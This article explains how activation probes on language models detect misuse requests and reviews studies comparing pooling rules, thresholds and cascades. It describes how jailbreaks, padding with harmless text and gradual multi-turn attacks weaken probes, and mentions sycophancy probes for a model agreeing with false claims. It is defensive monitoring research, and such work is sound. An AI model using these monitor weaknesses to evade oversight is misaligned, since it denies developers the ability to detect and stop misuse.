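# How probe design affects the detection of unfamiliar misuse: architecture, pooling, layers and cascades

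## How an activation probe turns a conversation into a score

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at each stage of its computation. AI developers now also train them to detect misuse. The probe gives each conversation a score, and a high score means the conversation probably contains a request for help with misuse such as a cyberattack or building a biological weapon.

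Developers already train their models to refuse such requests, but users find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. A common second defence is a separate language model that checks the traffic, which is expensive. Using one Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to screen the inputs of a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raises the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues.

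A probe is meant to do the same job with almost no extra computation. Probes are hard to rely on because of distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. How much a shift hurts depends partly on the probe's design: how it processes each token, how it combines the results, which layers it uses, and whether it is combined with a larger classifier.

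### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through its layers. Each layer revises the list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" differ after "river" and after "savings". The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 80,000 activations, or about 655 million numbers.

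Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, but a model has to represent what a text is about in order to continue it well. For many concepts, that representation is roughly a direction, and activations from texts that involve the concept lie further along it than activations from texts that don't. A misuse probe can detect harmful requests if the model represents them in a similar way.

Most probes use the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A probe can instead use the output of a layer's attention block or of its small internal neural network. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes experiments with both of these outputs.

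A probe adds little computation when the monitored model is running anyway, because the activations it reads already exist. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama-3.3-70B takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, while a simple probe on its activations takes 8,192, a ratio on the order of ten million to one. An outsider who wanted to probe the same conversation would first have to run the text through Llama, which requires the full 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

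### From activations to a decision

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes it compares for Google's Gemini models as variants of one pipeline, which also fits most other probe designs. For a text of $n$ tokens, the pipeline runs as follows.

1. Read: take the activation $x_j$ of each token $j$ at a chosen layer.
2. Transform: compute $y_j = T(x_j)$, where $T$ may leave the activation unchanged.
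3. Score: compute $s_j = v \cdot y_j$. The dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the products", and $v$ is a list of learned weights.
4. Pool: combine $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into a single number $z$.
5. Decide: compute $p = \sigma(z + b)$ and flag the text if $p > \tau$.

Here $b$ is a learned constant, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Kramár and colleagues read one layer, halfway up the model. A designer can also join the activations of several layers end to end into one longer $x_j$, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) do for Claude in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The remaining steps stay the same.

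A linear probe skips the transformation:

$$s_j = v \cdot x_j$$

Each number in the activation gets a fixed weight, and no number can alter what another contributes. An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network) lifts that restriction. In its simplest form,

$$s_j = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(A x_j)$$

where $A$ is a table of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Because of that cut-off, one feature of the text can count only when another is present. The MLP probe in *Telling FIBS* (2026) has 256 hidden units, meaning 256 rows in $A$. On activations as long as Llama's, that would come to about 2.1 million learned weights in $A$ against 8,192 for a linear probe, which is still tiny beside the 70 billion of the model itself.

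An attention probe changes the pooling. Besides $v$ it learns a second vector $q$, which determines how much each token counts:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \,(v \cdot y_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot y_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\,q \cdot y_k}}$$

The weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to 1, so $z$ is a weighted average of token scores. McKenzie and colleagues apply this directly to the activations. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through an MLP, then use several pairs of $q$ and $v$, called heads, and add their results. Two running totals, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, are enough to update the score with each new token without another pass over the whole text.

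The simpler pooling rules have no weights of their own to learn:

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad z_{\text{last}} = s_n, \qquad z_{\text{max}} = \max_j s_j$$

In an invented example, each word of the request "Write ransomware for me please" is one token. A linear probe gives the five tokens scores of −1, 4, −1, −1 and −2, with $b = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | $z$ | $p$ | Flagged? |
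|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−1 + 4 − 1 − 1 − 2) / 5 | −0.2 | 0.45 | no |
| Last token | score of "please" | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| Maximum | score of "ransomware" | 4 | 0.98 | yes |

An attention probe could give a result close to the maximum. If $q \cdot y_j$ is 3 for "ransomware" and 0 for the other tokens, "ransomware" receives 83% of the weight, so $z$ is about 3.1 and $p$ is about 0.96.

The example makes maximum pooling look better than it is. "My laptop has ransomware, help" is a harmless plea, but if "ransomware" also scores 4 there, maximum pooling flags it too. Mean pooling can miss harmful requests because harmless padding lowers the score, a weakness that matters greatly once prompts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Last-token pooling is better than it looks in the table. The final token's activation can carry information from everything before it, so a trained probe may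 find a usable signal there even when the word itself is "please". For the same reason, a real probe may score "ransomware" differently after "Write" than after "My laptop has".

Papers differ on whether pooling comes before or after scoring. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, merge the activations into a single vector before scoring it, except in their attention probe. For a linear probe with mean pooling, the order makes no difference because the score of an average equals the average of the scores. The order generally does matter with an MLP or max pooling. Scoring first also gives each token a score that can be inspected, and the token-by-token heatmaps in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) rely on these scores.

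### Training with one label per text

The developer collects example texts, runs them through the monitored model, saves the activations and gives each text a label $\ell$: 1 for harmful, 0 for harmless. Training then adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all texts:

$$-\left[\,\ell \log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

For the ransomware request, where $\ell = 1$, the loss is 0.80 for the mean-pooled probe ($p = 0.45$) and 0.02 for the maximum-pooled probe ($p = 0.98$). The monitored model does not change.

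Each label covers a whole text, which is a prompt in the work on Gemini and a prompt with its answer in the work on Claude. The label doesn't mark which words are harmful, so the pooling rule determines how much of each training correction goes to each token. Under mean pooling, every token score gets an equal push, so a harmful label pushes "for" and "me" toward "harmful" as strongly as "ransomware". Only training on other texts, where "for" and "me" appear harmlessly, corrects this. Under maximum pooling, the entire correction goes to the highest-scoring token, which helps if that token is the right one but teaches the probe nothing about the rest of the text. Attention pooling distributes the correction according to weights that are themselves still being trained.

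### Choosing the threshold

Training yields a score, but the developer must still choose the threshold $\tau$. Choosing the value that works best on the test set makes the reported error too low. Suppose a developer has 100 harmless test texts and sets $\tau$ to the highest score among them. The measured false-positive rate is zero because none of those texts scores above $\tau$. But the next harmless text from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all 100, so the expected false-positive rate is about 1%. After deployment, the developer has no labelled answers to tune on.

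Developers therefore set the threshold on separate validation data. Kramár and colleagues choose the $\tau$ with the smallest weighted average error on this data, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. They then test the threshold on different kinds of data, which is closer to how it will be used in deployment. For instance, the ordinary traffic in their test set consists entirely of coding requests, which are absent from the ordinary traffic in their validation set. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a simpler rule for their probe experiments, setting the threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

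### Measuring errors

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a classifier flags. The miss rate, which papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate, so either rate means little without the other.

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful input scores above a randomly drawn harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the harmful inputs score 4 and 1 and the harmless ones score 2, 0 and −1, the harmful input scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.83. It is also the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful inputs detected against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax.

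AUROC covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a deployed monitor can use only the lowest rates. A probe that detects no attacks until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and every attack from there on, has an AUROC of 0.99 but is useless to anyone who needs a rate of 0.5%. For this reason McKenzie and colleagues, like Tyagi and Heimersheim, also report the share of harmful inputs detected at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. That figure is easier to interpret but noisier, since in a test set with 500 harmless texts it depends on the five that score highest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compromise with a "log-space" AUROC, which spaces false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% logarithmically so that the low rates carry more weight.

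Even a 1% false-positive rate produces far too many false alarms when nearly all traffic is harmless, as those authors assume. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a probe catches 90% of attacks at that rate, then out of a million conversations it correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one flag in twelve would be correct, and at roughly 0.009%, half would be. The problem doesn't show up in test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, such as the ones McKenzie and colleagues and Tyagi and Heimersheim use, because about 99 in 100 of the same probe's flags would be correct there.

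How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag makes the system refuse to answer, a 1% rate turns away thousands of ordinary users to stop 90 bad requests. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* lists even a 0.38% rise in refusals of harmless queries as a drawback of the company's earlier classifiers. If a flag only passes the conversation to a larger classifier, an arrangement known as a cascade, a 1% rate may be acceptable.

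### Inputs unlike the training data

All these measures describe a classifier on one set of inputs. A distribution shift can damage the ranking, so that harmful texts no longer score above harmless ones. It can also preserve the ranking but make the old threshold unsuitable. If every score on a new kind of input is 2 points higher, the AUROC within that kind of input stays the same, but the false-positive rate at the old $\tau$ rises.

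The most obvious shift is in length. The short attack prompts in the Gemini work stay under 10,000 tokens, whereas its long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 and consist mostly of code from public repositories. The long attacks contain a harmful request at the start of such material, at the end, or just before the final repository. Conversations over several turns pose a different problem, because an attacker can start with innocent or ambiguous questions and escalate step by step, so the intent is apparent only from the whole exchange.

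A jailbreak changes the wording of a request but keeps its aim. Some jailbreaks are mechanical, such as a string of characters that the attacker appends to any request, and others rewrite the request as part of a story. A developer can train a probe on known jailbreaks, but attackers keep inventing new ones, and the probe's performance on the old ones may not predict how well it detects the new ones.

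The remaining shift, to hard negatives, could raise the false-positive rate. Hard negatives are harmless inputs that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software, a request to check one's own code for vulnerabilities, or an exercise from a security course. They share most of their vocabulary with real attacks. Kramár and colleagues also include multi-turn conversations about security that follow the pattern of a gradual attack but never become malicious.

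## Anthropic's bioweapon-prompt probes: a plain average against a running score

In a study published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in June 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared three linear probes for detecting requests for help with biological weapons. One was a mean-pooled probe, whose score drops when harmless text is added. They wanted to replace separate classifiers with something that needs less computation. Anthropic says the first such classifiers to screen Claude's traffic added 23.7% to its computation.

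The study covers only prompts. A detector that reads the prompt works on the same text as the main model, so it can reuse the main model's computation. Prompts also make up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes. The drawback is that a vague prompt gets the same score whether the model gives dangerous instructions or refuses.

### Training prompts and test prompts

Claude 3.5 models wrote about 70,000 training prompts based on a "constitution", a written description of permitted and restricted content. Half of the prompts were attempts to get information about building bioweapons, and half were harmless. The researchers then transformed the prompts using jailbreak templates, other languages, ciphers, and "pre-fills", which supply the opening words of the model's answer.

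The researchers made about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts by transforming a fixed set of dangerous biology questions. Some of the transformations were familiar from training and others were held out, so this part of the test is only partly unfamiliar. The other 2,500 or so harmful prompts came from red-teamers, people Anthropic had invited to break an earlier safeguard, and the researchers kept only those that had drawn a harmful answer. The harmless test prompts include OR-Bench, a collection with many hard negatives, though few of them concern weapons. False-positive rates on OR-Bench should be well above those on ordinary traffic.

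The study's main measure is log-space AUROC. Let $D(f)$ be the share of harmful prompts detected at false-positive rate $f$. The measure is the average height of this curve between $f = 0.1\%$ and $f = 10\%$, on an axis where each tenfold increase takes up the same width:

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} D(10^{u})\,du$$

Dividing by 2 gives a perfect detector a value of 1, because the range spans two powers of ten. False-positive rates from 0.1% to 1% account for half of the result, compared with less than 1% in an ordinary AUROC. The useless probe with an ordinary AUROC of 0.99, which catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, gets a log-space AUROC of only 0.5. Random guessing gets about 0.02, so a value such as 0.26 is poor but well above chance.

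### How a long prompt dilutes the mean

To train the mean-token probe, the researchers averaged each prompt's token activations into one vector and fitted the weights $v$ by logistic regression. This meant they had to store only one vector per prompt, while every token still contributed to it. At test time, the probe also scores the average.

An invented example shows the trouble with this. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens that score +4 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of $n$ tokens the mean is

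$$\frac{50 \times 4 - (n - 50)}{n} = \frac{250}{n} - 1$$

| Prompt length | Mean score | Lead over a prompt with no harmful tokens | Peak of the running average described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | +0.25 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 tokens | −0.88 | 0.125 | 0.98 |
| 20,000 tokens | −0.99 | 0.0125 | 0.98 |

The request is the same in every row. A developer could lower the threshold to catch the longest prompt, but that would work only if harmless prompts all had almost exactly the same mean, which they don't. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 200 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the lead of 1.25 is nearly 18 times that. At 20,000 tokens the standard deviation is 0.007, and the lead is less than twice that. The means of real prompts vary more, because a text about medicine may score a little higher throughout than one about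 gardening, and that difference doesn't average out over a longer text.

The topic of the harmless texts can also affect how well a mean probe works at moderate lengths. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a 2026 follow-up on open models with exchanges of roughly 3,000 tokens, includes a mean probe among its baselines. On Google's Gemma 2, that probe had a log-space AUROC above 95% when the harmless texts came from general chatbot traffic, but 26% on a set of harmful and harmless conversations that were all about biology. A test on requests for chemical weapons isolates the effect of topic better, because both harmless sets came from WildChat. With Llama 3.1, the mean probe scored 56% against harmless chats on other subjects and 31% against harmless chats about chemistry. Every pooling rule in the test scored lower on the chemistry chats, and the mean probe's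 score fell the most. This may be because averaging over a whole text captures its subject better than its intent.

### The running score

The exponential moving average (EMA) probe is trained the same way as the mean-token probe and differs only in how it is used at test time.

1. Score every token separately and squeeze the result between 0 and 1: $r_j = \sigma(v \cdot x_j)$.
2. Update a running average: $m_j = 0.5\,r_j + 0.5\,m_{j-1}$, starting from $m_0 = 0$.
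3. Take the highest value of $m_j$ anywhere in the prompt as the prompt's score.

The latest token counts for half of the running average, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, so the last four tokens make up 94% of it. In the example, a harmful token has $r = 0.98$ and a harmless one $r = 0.27$. When the request begins, the running average rises from 0.27 to 0.63 on the first token, then to 0.80 and 0.89, and reaches 0.98 by the seventh. Adding another 19,800 harmless tokens before or after the request does not change that peak.

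Weights learned from averages can work on single tokens because a linear probe gives the same result whether averaging comes before or after scoring. But single-token activations vary far more than averages over a whole prompt, and training never included them on their own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore penalised large weights 100 times as strongly in the mean-trained probe as in the suffix probe, since a weaker penalty could cause numerical problems at the token level.

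Squeezing the scores before averaging them also means that one token can move the running average at most halfway to 1, however extreme its raw score. Kramár and colleagues, who later tried an EMA probe on Gemini, describe it as averaging the raw scores instead. In that version, a single token with a raw score of 40 would push the average to around 20.

Even with the squeezing, a short run of suspicious words can raise the peak. A pathogen's name that breaks into three tokens, each scoring +4, takes the running average to 0.89, whether it appears in a crossword clue or an attack. A longer prompt gives more chances for such a run, and the peak can't fall as text is added. This is why the EMA probe raised false alarms on Gemini's long harmless prompts. The probe also depends on the harmful tokens being close together. If harmful and harmless tokens alternate in the example, the peak drops from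 0.98 to 0.74.

A longer memory might help with both problems. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments. *Segment-Level Coherence* compares weights from 0.1 to 0.7 for two newer probes on Llama 3.1, and detection got steadily worse as the weight rose. At 0.1, the latest 26 or so tokens account for 94% of the running average, compared with the latest four at 0.5. Those probes were trained on windows of 16 tokens rather than on whole-prompt means, so the best weight for the original EMA probe could be different.

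### Asking a question and reading the last token

The suffix probe handles length differently. The researchers append a fixed passage to the prompt, asking the model whether the text contains information that enables biological harm. In it, they warn that the harmful part may be buried in other text, written as fiction or hidden behind code words, and they tell the model not to be overzealous. The passage ends partway through the answer, with the words "The dialog was". The probe reads only the activation of the final token, where the model would next write "harmful" or "not harmful".

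In an ordinary prompt, the last token could be anything, and part of its activation reflects the token itself and the sentence it ends. With the suffix, the last token is always the same, so differences in its activation between prompts come from the preceding text. The question also leads the model to gather the relevant information there. Cunningham and colleagues took the idea of a consistent position from Bricken and colleagues (2024), whose work on the Transformer Circuits Thread also dealt with bioweapon prompts. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) points to work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who used the same technique to detect deception. They asked a model a follow-up question, probed its activations, and got strong results.

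*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared using the last token with using the mean over all tokens on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even without a question, the last token did better by 2.1 to 2.6 points of F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful inputs caught. But adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the last-token detector's F1 on Llama from 86.3 to 81.5. A developer's suffix should help because it always comes after any padding the attacker adds, though the model still has to find the request before the padding.

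The suffix takes more compute than the EMA probe because the main model has to process the extra tokens, which can also delay the start of the answer. A 150-token suffix adds roughly 15% to the compute needed to read a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.15% for a 100,000-token prompt. The suffix's question is also specific to biology, so a developer who wanted to cover cyberattacks as well would need a broader question or a second suffix. An EMA probe would need only another list of weights.

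### Where the probes ranked

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained complete language models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family as dedicated classifiers. The four smaller ones took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the largest, which was also the main model they probed.

| Detector | Approximate extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Log-space AUROC compared with the dedicated classifiers |
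|---|---|---|
| Mean-token probe | 0.1% | below the smallest (0.6%) |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% models |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between the 2% and 9% models |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% | about level with the 25% model |

The study's clearest result is that the whole gap between the EMA probe and the mean-token probe comes from pooling at test time, since the two share the same weights. How much of the gap comes from long prompts is less clear, because the ranking combines prompts of all lengths. The EMA and suffix probes performed about equally well, so the suffix's extra compute is hard to justify when the probe is used alone. The EMA probe also did better than the suffix probe as a first filter in front of a larger classifier.

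The compute figures in the table are rough. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential, and the study marks the figures for the EMA probe, the mean-token probe and the retrained layer as illustrative. For a linear probe, 0.1% is probably far too high, judging by McKenzie and colleagues' count of operations for Llama-3.3-70B. The small dedicated classifiers could also do better than they did here. The researchers trained each on an amount of data proportional to its size, and a developer who wanted a classifier that uses little compute could train a small one for much longer.

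A bigger reservation is that the red-teamers were attacking Claude 3.5 models and neither knew about these detectors nor had access to them. Their prompts are a fair test of whether a detector generalises from synthetic prompts to human ones, but not of how it performs against an attacker who can use its feedback to search for prompts it misses. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust than separate classifiers against such attackers, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack. When an attacker changes a prompt's wording to sway the model's answer, the activations the probe reads change too.

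### Retraining the final layer

The method in the last row of the table is a compromise between a probe and a dedicated classifier. The researchers copied the final layer of the main model and trained the copy to complete the suffix with "harmful" or "not". The earlier layers process the prompt once and pass their output to both final layers. The original produces the answer for the user, and the copy produces the verdict. Training the main model itself to classify would avoid the extra layer, but it could change how the model behaves elsewhere, and every fix to the detector would require changing the product.

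Retraining one layer worked nearly as well as the largest dedicated classifier, a full copy of the main model trained for the task. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement, and these versions differed no more than runs trained on the same data in a different order. This fits with the researchers' early probing experiments, in which linear probes did consistently well right up to the final layer. Most of the information needed to recognise a harmful request is apparently present before any retraining.

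Validation loss did not predict how well the partly retrained models would do on the test prompts. The researchers measured it on the last 100 batches of training, about 3,200 prompts. These came from the same source as the rest of the training data but were new to each classifier, which trained on every prompt only once. The partly retrained models had a much higher loss than fully trained models with the same test performance. Their losses were similar to those of much smaller dedicated classifiers, which did far worse on the test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the partly retrained models inherit better generalisation from the large model they are built on. A developer who compared only validation losses would have had no reason to prefer the retrained layer to a small classifier that misses many more of the unfamiliar attacks. The finding is for retrained layers, not probes,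 but anyone choosing between designs faces the same practical problem.

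## Probes for high-stakes conversations: six pooling rules compared

Averaging over all tokens produced the weakest of Anthropic's bioweapon probes, but it was among the best of six pooling rules in the study that McKenzie and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Their texts are far shorter, and their probes are meant to detect high-stakes conversations instead, in which what the model says or does could have serious real-world consequences.

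### A broader target than misuse

Many high-stakes conversations are innocent. In one training example, a coastal town asks how to gather evidence against a chemical plant that is illegally dumping waste. This counts as high-stakes, but no developer would want a monitor to block it. The study therefore can't measure how often a misuse probe would raise false alarms over harmless questions on dangerous subjects, because many such questions count as correct detections here. It does test how well pooling rules trained on synthetic text work on real text, which is relevant to misuse probes if signs of misuse appear in similar parts of a conversation to signs of high stakes.

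GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the training data. It first described pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kind of user. Then it wrote a message for each situation, in one of four languages and with varying tone and length. In early versions, certain words revealed whether a message was high-stakes, so the researchers removed messages that contained the most revealing ones. GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped messages that it rated 4 to 7 or was unsure how to rate. About 8,000 messages remained, typically around 100 tokens long.

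The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80. McKenzie and colleagues trained each design three times with different random seeds and tested it on six datasets.

| Test set | Content | Average length in tokens | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | conversations involving harmful requests | 276 | 2,984 |
| ToolACE | synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 804 | 734 |
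| MT Samples | medical reports | 785 | 604 |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 328 | 86 |
| Mental Health | social-media posts | 170 | 540 |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to draw out harmful answers | 23 | 1,513 |

All six test datasets differ a lot from the training data in both vocabulary and format. The researchers used development portions of the first four to help choose between designs, so only Mental Health and Aya Redteaming were completely new.

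GPT-4o labelled the test texts too, and the researchers again discarded the ambiguous ones, which makes the test easier than real traffic. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On Aya Redteaming, those figures were 75% and 58%. The researchers acknowledge that a probe could do well partly by learning GPT-4o's idea of what is high-stakes, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts.

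### Softmax pooling and rolling means

Four of the six rules are mean, max, last-token and attention pooling. As far as the researchers knew, the other two had not been used in activation probes before.

Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which a token's own score determines its weight:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j s_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\phi}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_k/\phi}}$$

The constant $\phi$, called the temperature, sets how strongly the average favours high scores. The result approaches the plain mean as $\phi$ grows and the maximum as $\phi$ shrinks towards zero. McKenzie and colleagues used $\phi = 5$. For the invented request "Write ransomware for me please", with scores of −1, 4, −1, −1 and −2, that temperature gives "ransomware" 42% of the weight and produces a weighted average of 0.95, compared with a mean of −0.2 and a maximum of 4. At $\phi = 1$ the weighted average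 would be 3.9, close to the maximum.

An attention probe uses a separate vector to compute the weights, so it can learn to ignore a high-scoring token. A softmax probe always gives the highest-scoring token the most weight, but it has half as many numbers to learn.

Maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every run of $T$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$z = \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$$

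The researchers set $T = 40$, so one token that scores +4 among others that score −1 raises the average only from −1 to −0.88. A 40-token request in which every token scores +4 raises it to 4, however much harmless text surrounds the request. This test is stricter than the EMA probe's running average, which three or four high-scoring tokens in a row can push most of the way up.

### How the six rules ranked

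| Pooling rule | Tokens that set the score | Result on the test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | all, with learned weights | among the best three |
| Softmax | all, favouring high scores | among the best three, slightly above attention on average |
| Mean | all, equally | among the best three |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest-scoring run of 40 | behind, but close on MTS Dialog |
| Maximum | the highest-scoring one | behind, but close on MTS Dialog |
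| Last token | the final one | consistently poor |

The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.92 across the six sets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test data. McKenzie and colleagues chose attention for their remaining experiments because it did best on the development data, averaging more than 0.95. Softmax then scored slightly higher on the test data, so these results give no reason to prefer one over the other.

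The two maximum-based rules did well on MTS Dialog, but this is weak evidence because the set has only 86 texts. An AUROC of 0.9 measured on 43 high-stakes and 43 low-stakes texts has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. The error bars in the comparison don't include this uncertainty, since they reflect differences between three training runs evaluated on the same texts. If the result is real, single words, such as the name of a symptom, may reveal the stakes in these conversations. The researchers suggest a similar explanation.

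*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* used the same six datasets with models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. The established pooling rules again scored close together on these datasets, but they differed much more on the study's chemical and biological exchanges, which are about ten times as long. The paper attributes its own method's smaller advantage on the six datasets to short texts and a loose definition of "high-stakes".

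Short texts are probably another reason the mean did so well for McKenzie and colleagues. None of their texts exceeds about 4,000 tokens, so harmless padding can't dilute a score much. In a long prompt, softmax pooling at their temperature would not do much better than the mean. In the earlier example, a 50-token request scores +4 per token in a 20,000-token prompt that otherwise scores −1 per token. Softmax pooling gives that prompt −0.97, which is only 0.03 above a prompt with no request, compared with 0.01 above for the mean.

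### Whether the whole conversation matters

McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by arguing that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and that only attention, softmax and mean pooling take every token into account. This is plausible, since "I feel dizzy" is more worrying after an overdose than after a long flight, but their comparison doesn't establish it.

The final token can reflect the whole text, so the last-token probe may have done badly only because nothing like Anthropic's suffix question prompted the model to gather the relevant information there. The researchers also trained each probe through its own pooling rule, which may have given the maximum-pooled probe worse weights. Nobody tested that probe with weights learned from averages, as in Anthropic's EMA probe, so the probes with maximum-based rules may have lost because of how they were trained,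 not because they ignored context.

The Aya prompts can help separate the two explanations. They average 23 tokens, so most fit inside a single 40-token window. If the code averages whatever tokens there are, the rolling rule matches the mean for these prompts and loses no context. Yet the researchers mention only MTS Dialog as a set where the maximum-based rules nearly caught up. If the rolling rule did trail the mean on Aya, the cause must be its weights.

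Other detection tasks better support the general idea that the pooling rule should suit where the evidence lies. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, includes probes for sycophancy, here meaning a model's agreement with a user's false claim. The replies follow a fixed pattern, and the word that shows whether the model agrees comes near the end. On unfamiliar maths questions, the best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.88, the attention probe 0.86, and the better of two mean-pooled probes 0.83. Mean pooling averaged the decisive word with a dozen or so uninformative ones. The attention probe did nearly as well as the last-token probe because it could learn to give the decisive word more weight.

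Two studies of hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, got opposite results when they compared the last token with the mean over tokens, but they took the last token at different points. A last-token probe can only do well if the evidence has appeared by that point. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer, and reports that the mean over the answer's tokens worked better in three model families. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) used the last token after the answer and reports that it beat the mean in four models, by 0.04 to 0.24 AUROC.

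Some misuse, such as a gradual attack over several turns, resembles the high-stakes case. A request for malware in a long document is closer to the sycophancy case, except that the decisive words could be anywhere. A developer who expects both kinds of misuse can't choose a pooling rule from the high-stakes results alone.

### Few detections at a 1% false-positive rate

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes texts. The best language-model baseline, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to judge the stakes, detected 55%. Their AUROCs were closer, at 0.916 for the attention probe and 0.929 for the prompted model. The probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on AUROC but detected fewer high-stakes texts than it did at the 1% rate, so a developer who needed that rate but compared only AUROCs would have wrongly picked a probe over the 8B model.

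Detection at a 1% false-positive rate was low on every dataset except MT Samples. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest that a probe with a false-positive rate of 20 to 40% could still be a useful first filter.

The probes' errors also differ by dataset. On Mental Health, the probes raised false alarms over short remarks with no context, such as "Seriously kidding". On ToolACE, they often missed high-stakes texts because the danger lay in how someone would use the answer. For example, a stock price is routine information unless a financial company's trading system depends on it, and no pooling rule can detect that if the conversation doesn't mention it.

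### What a few labelled examples add

To test how quickly a probe adapts, McKenzie and colleagues also took a probe trained on the synthetic data and trained it further on labelled texts from the development portion of a test set, half of them high-stakes. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 of these examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any prompted baseline. Probes trained first on the synthetic data did better than probes trained only on the new examples, even with 256 of them.

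The gain shows how much of the original error came from the mismatch between synthetic and real text. It is less encouraging for misuse, where an attacker often causes the mismatch. A developer can collect 32 examples of a new kind of customer conversation but has no labeled examples of a new jailbreak when it first appears, and the first successful attempts may be the ones that do the damage. The comparison with the baselines is also uneven because the researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training.

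With little training data of any kind, the mean probe performed best of the three leading designs. Attention and softmax pooling needed more examples to reach their best results. The number of learned weights can't fully explain this, since a softmax probe has exactly as many as a mean probe. A likelier cause is that both methods use learned values to decide how much each token counts. Those values are poor early in training, so the probe may focus on the wrong tokens and learn from them. The mean probe avoids this problem because it weights every token equally. It may be the safer first choice for a rare kind of misuse with only a few dozen known cases, at least for short texts.

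### Prompts that mislead the attention probe

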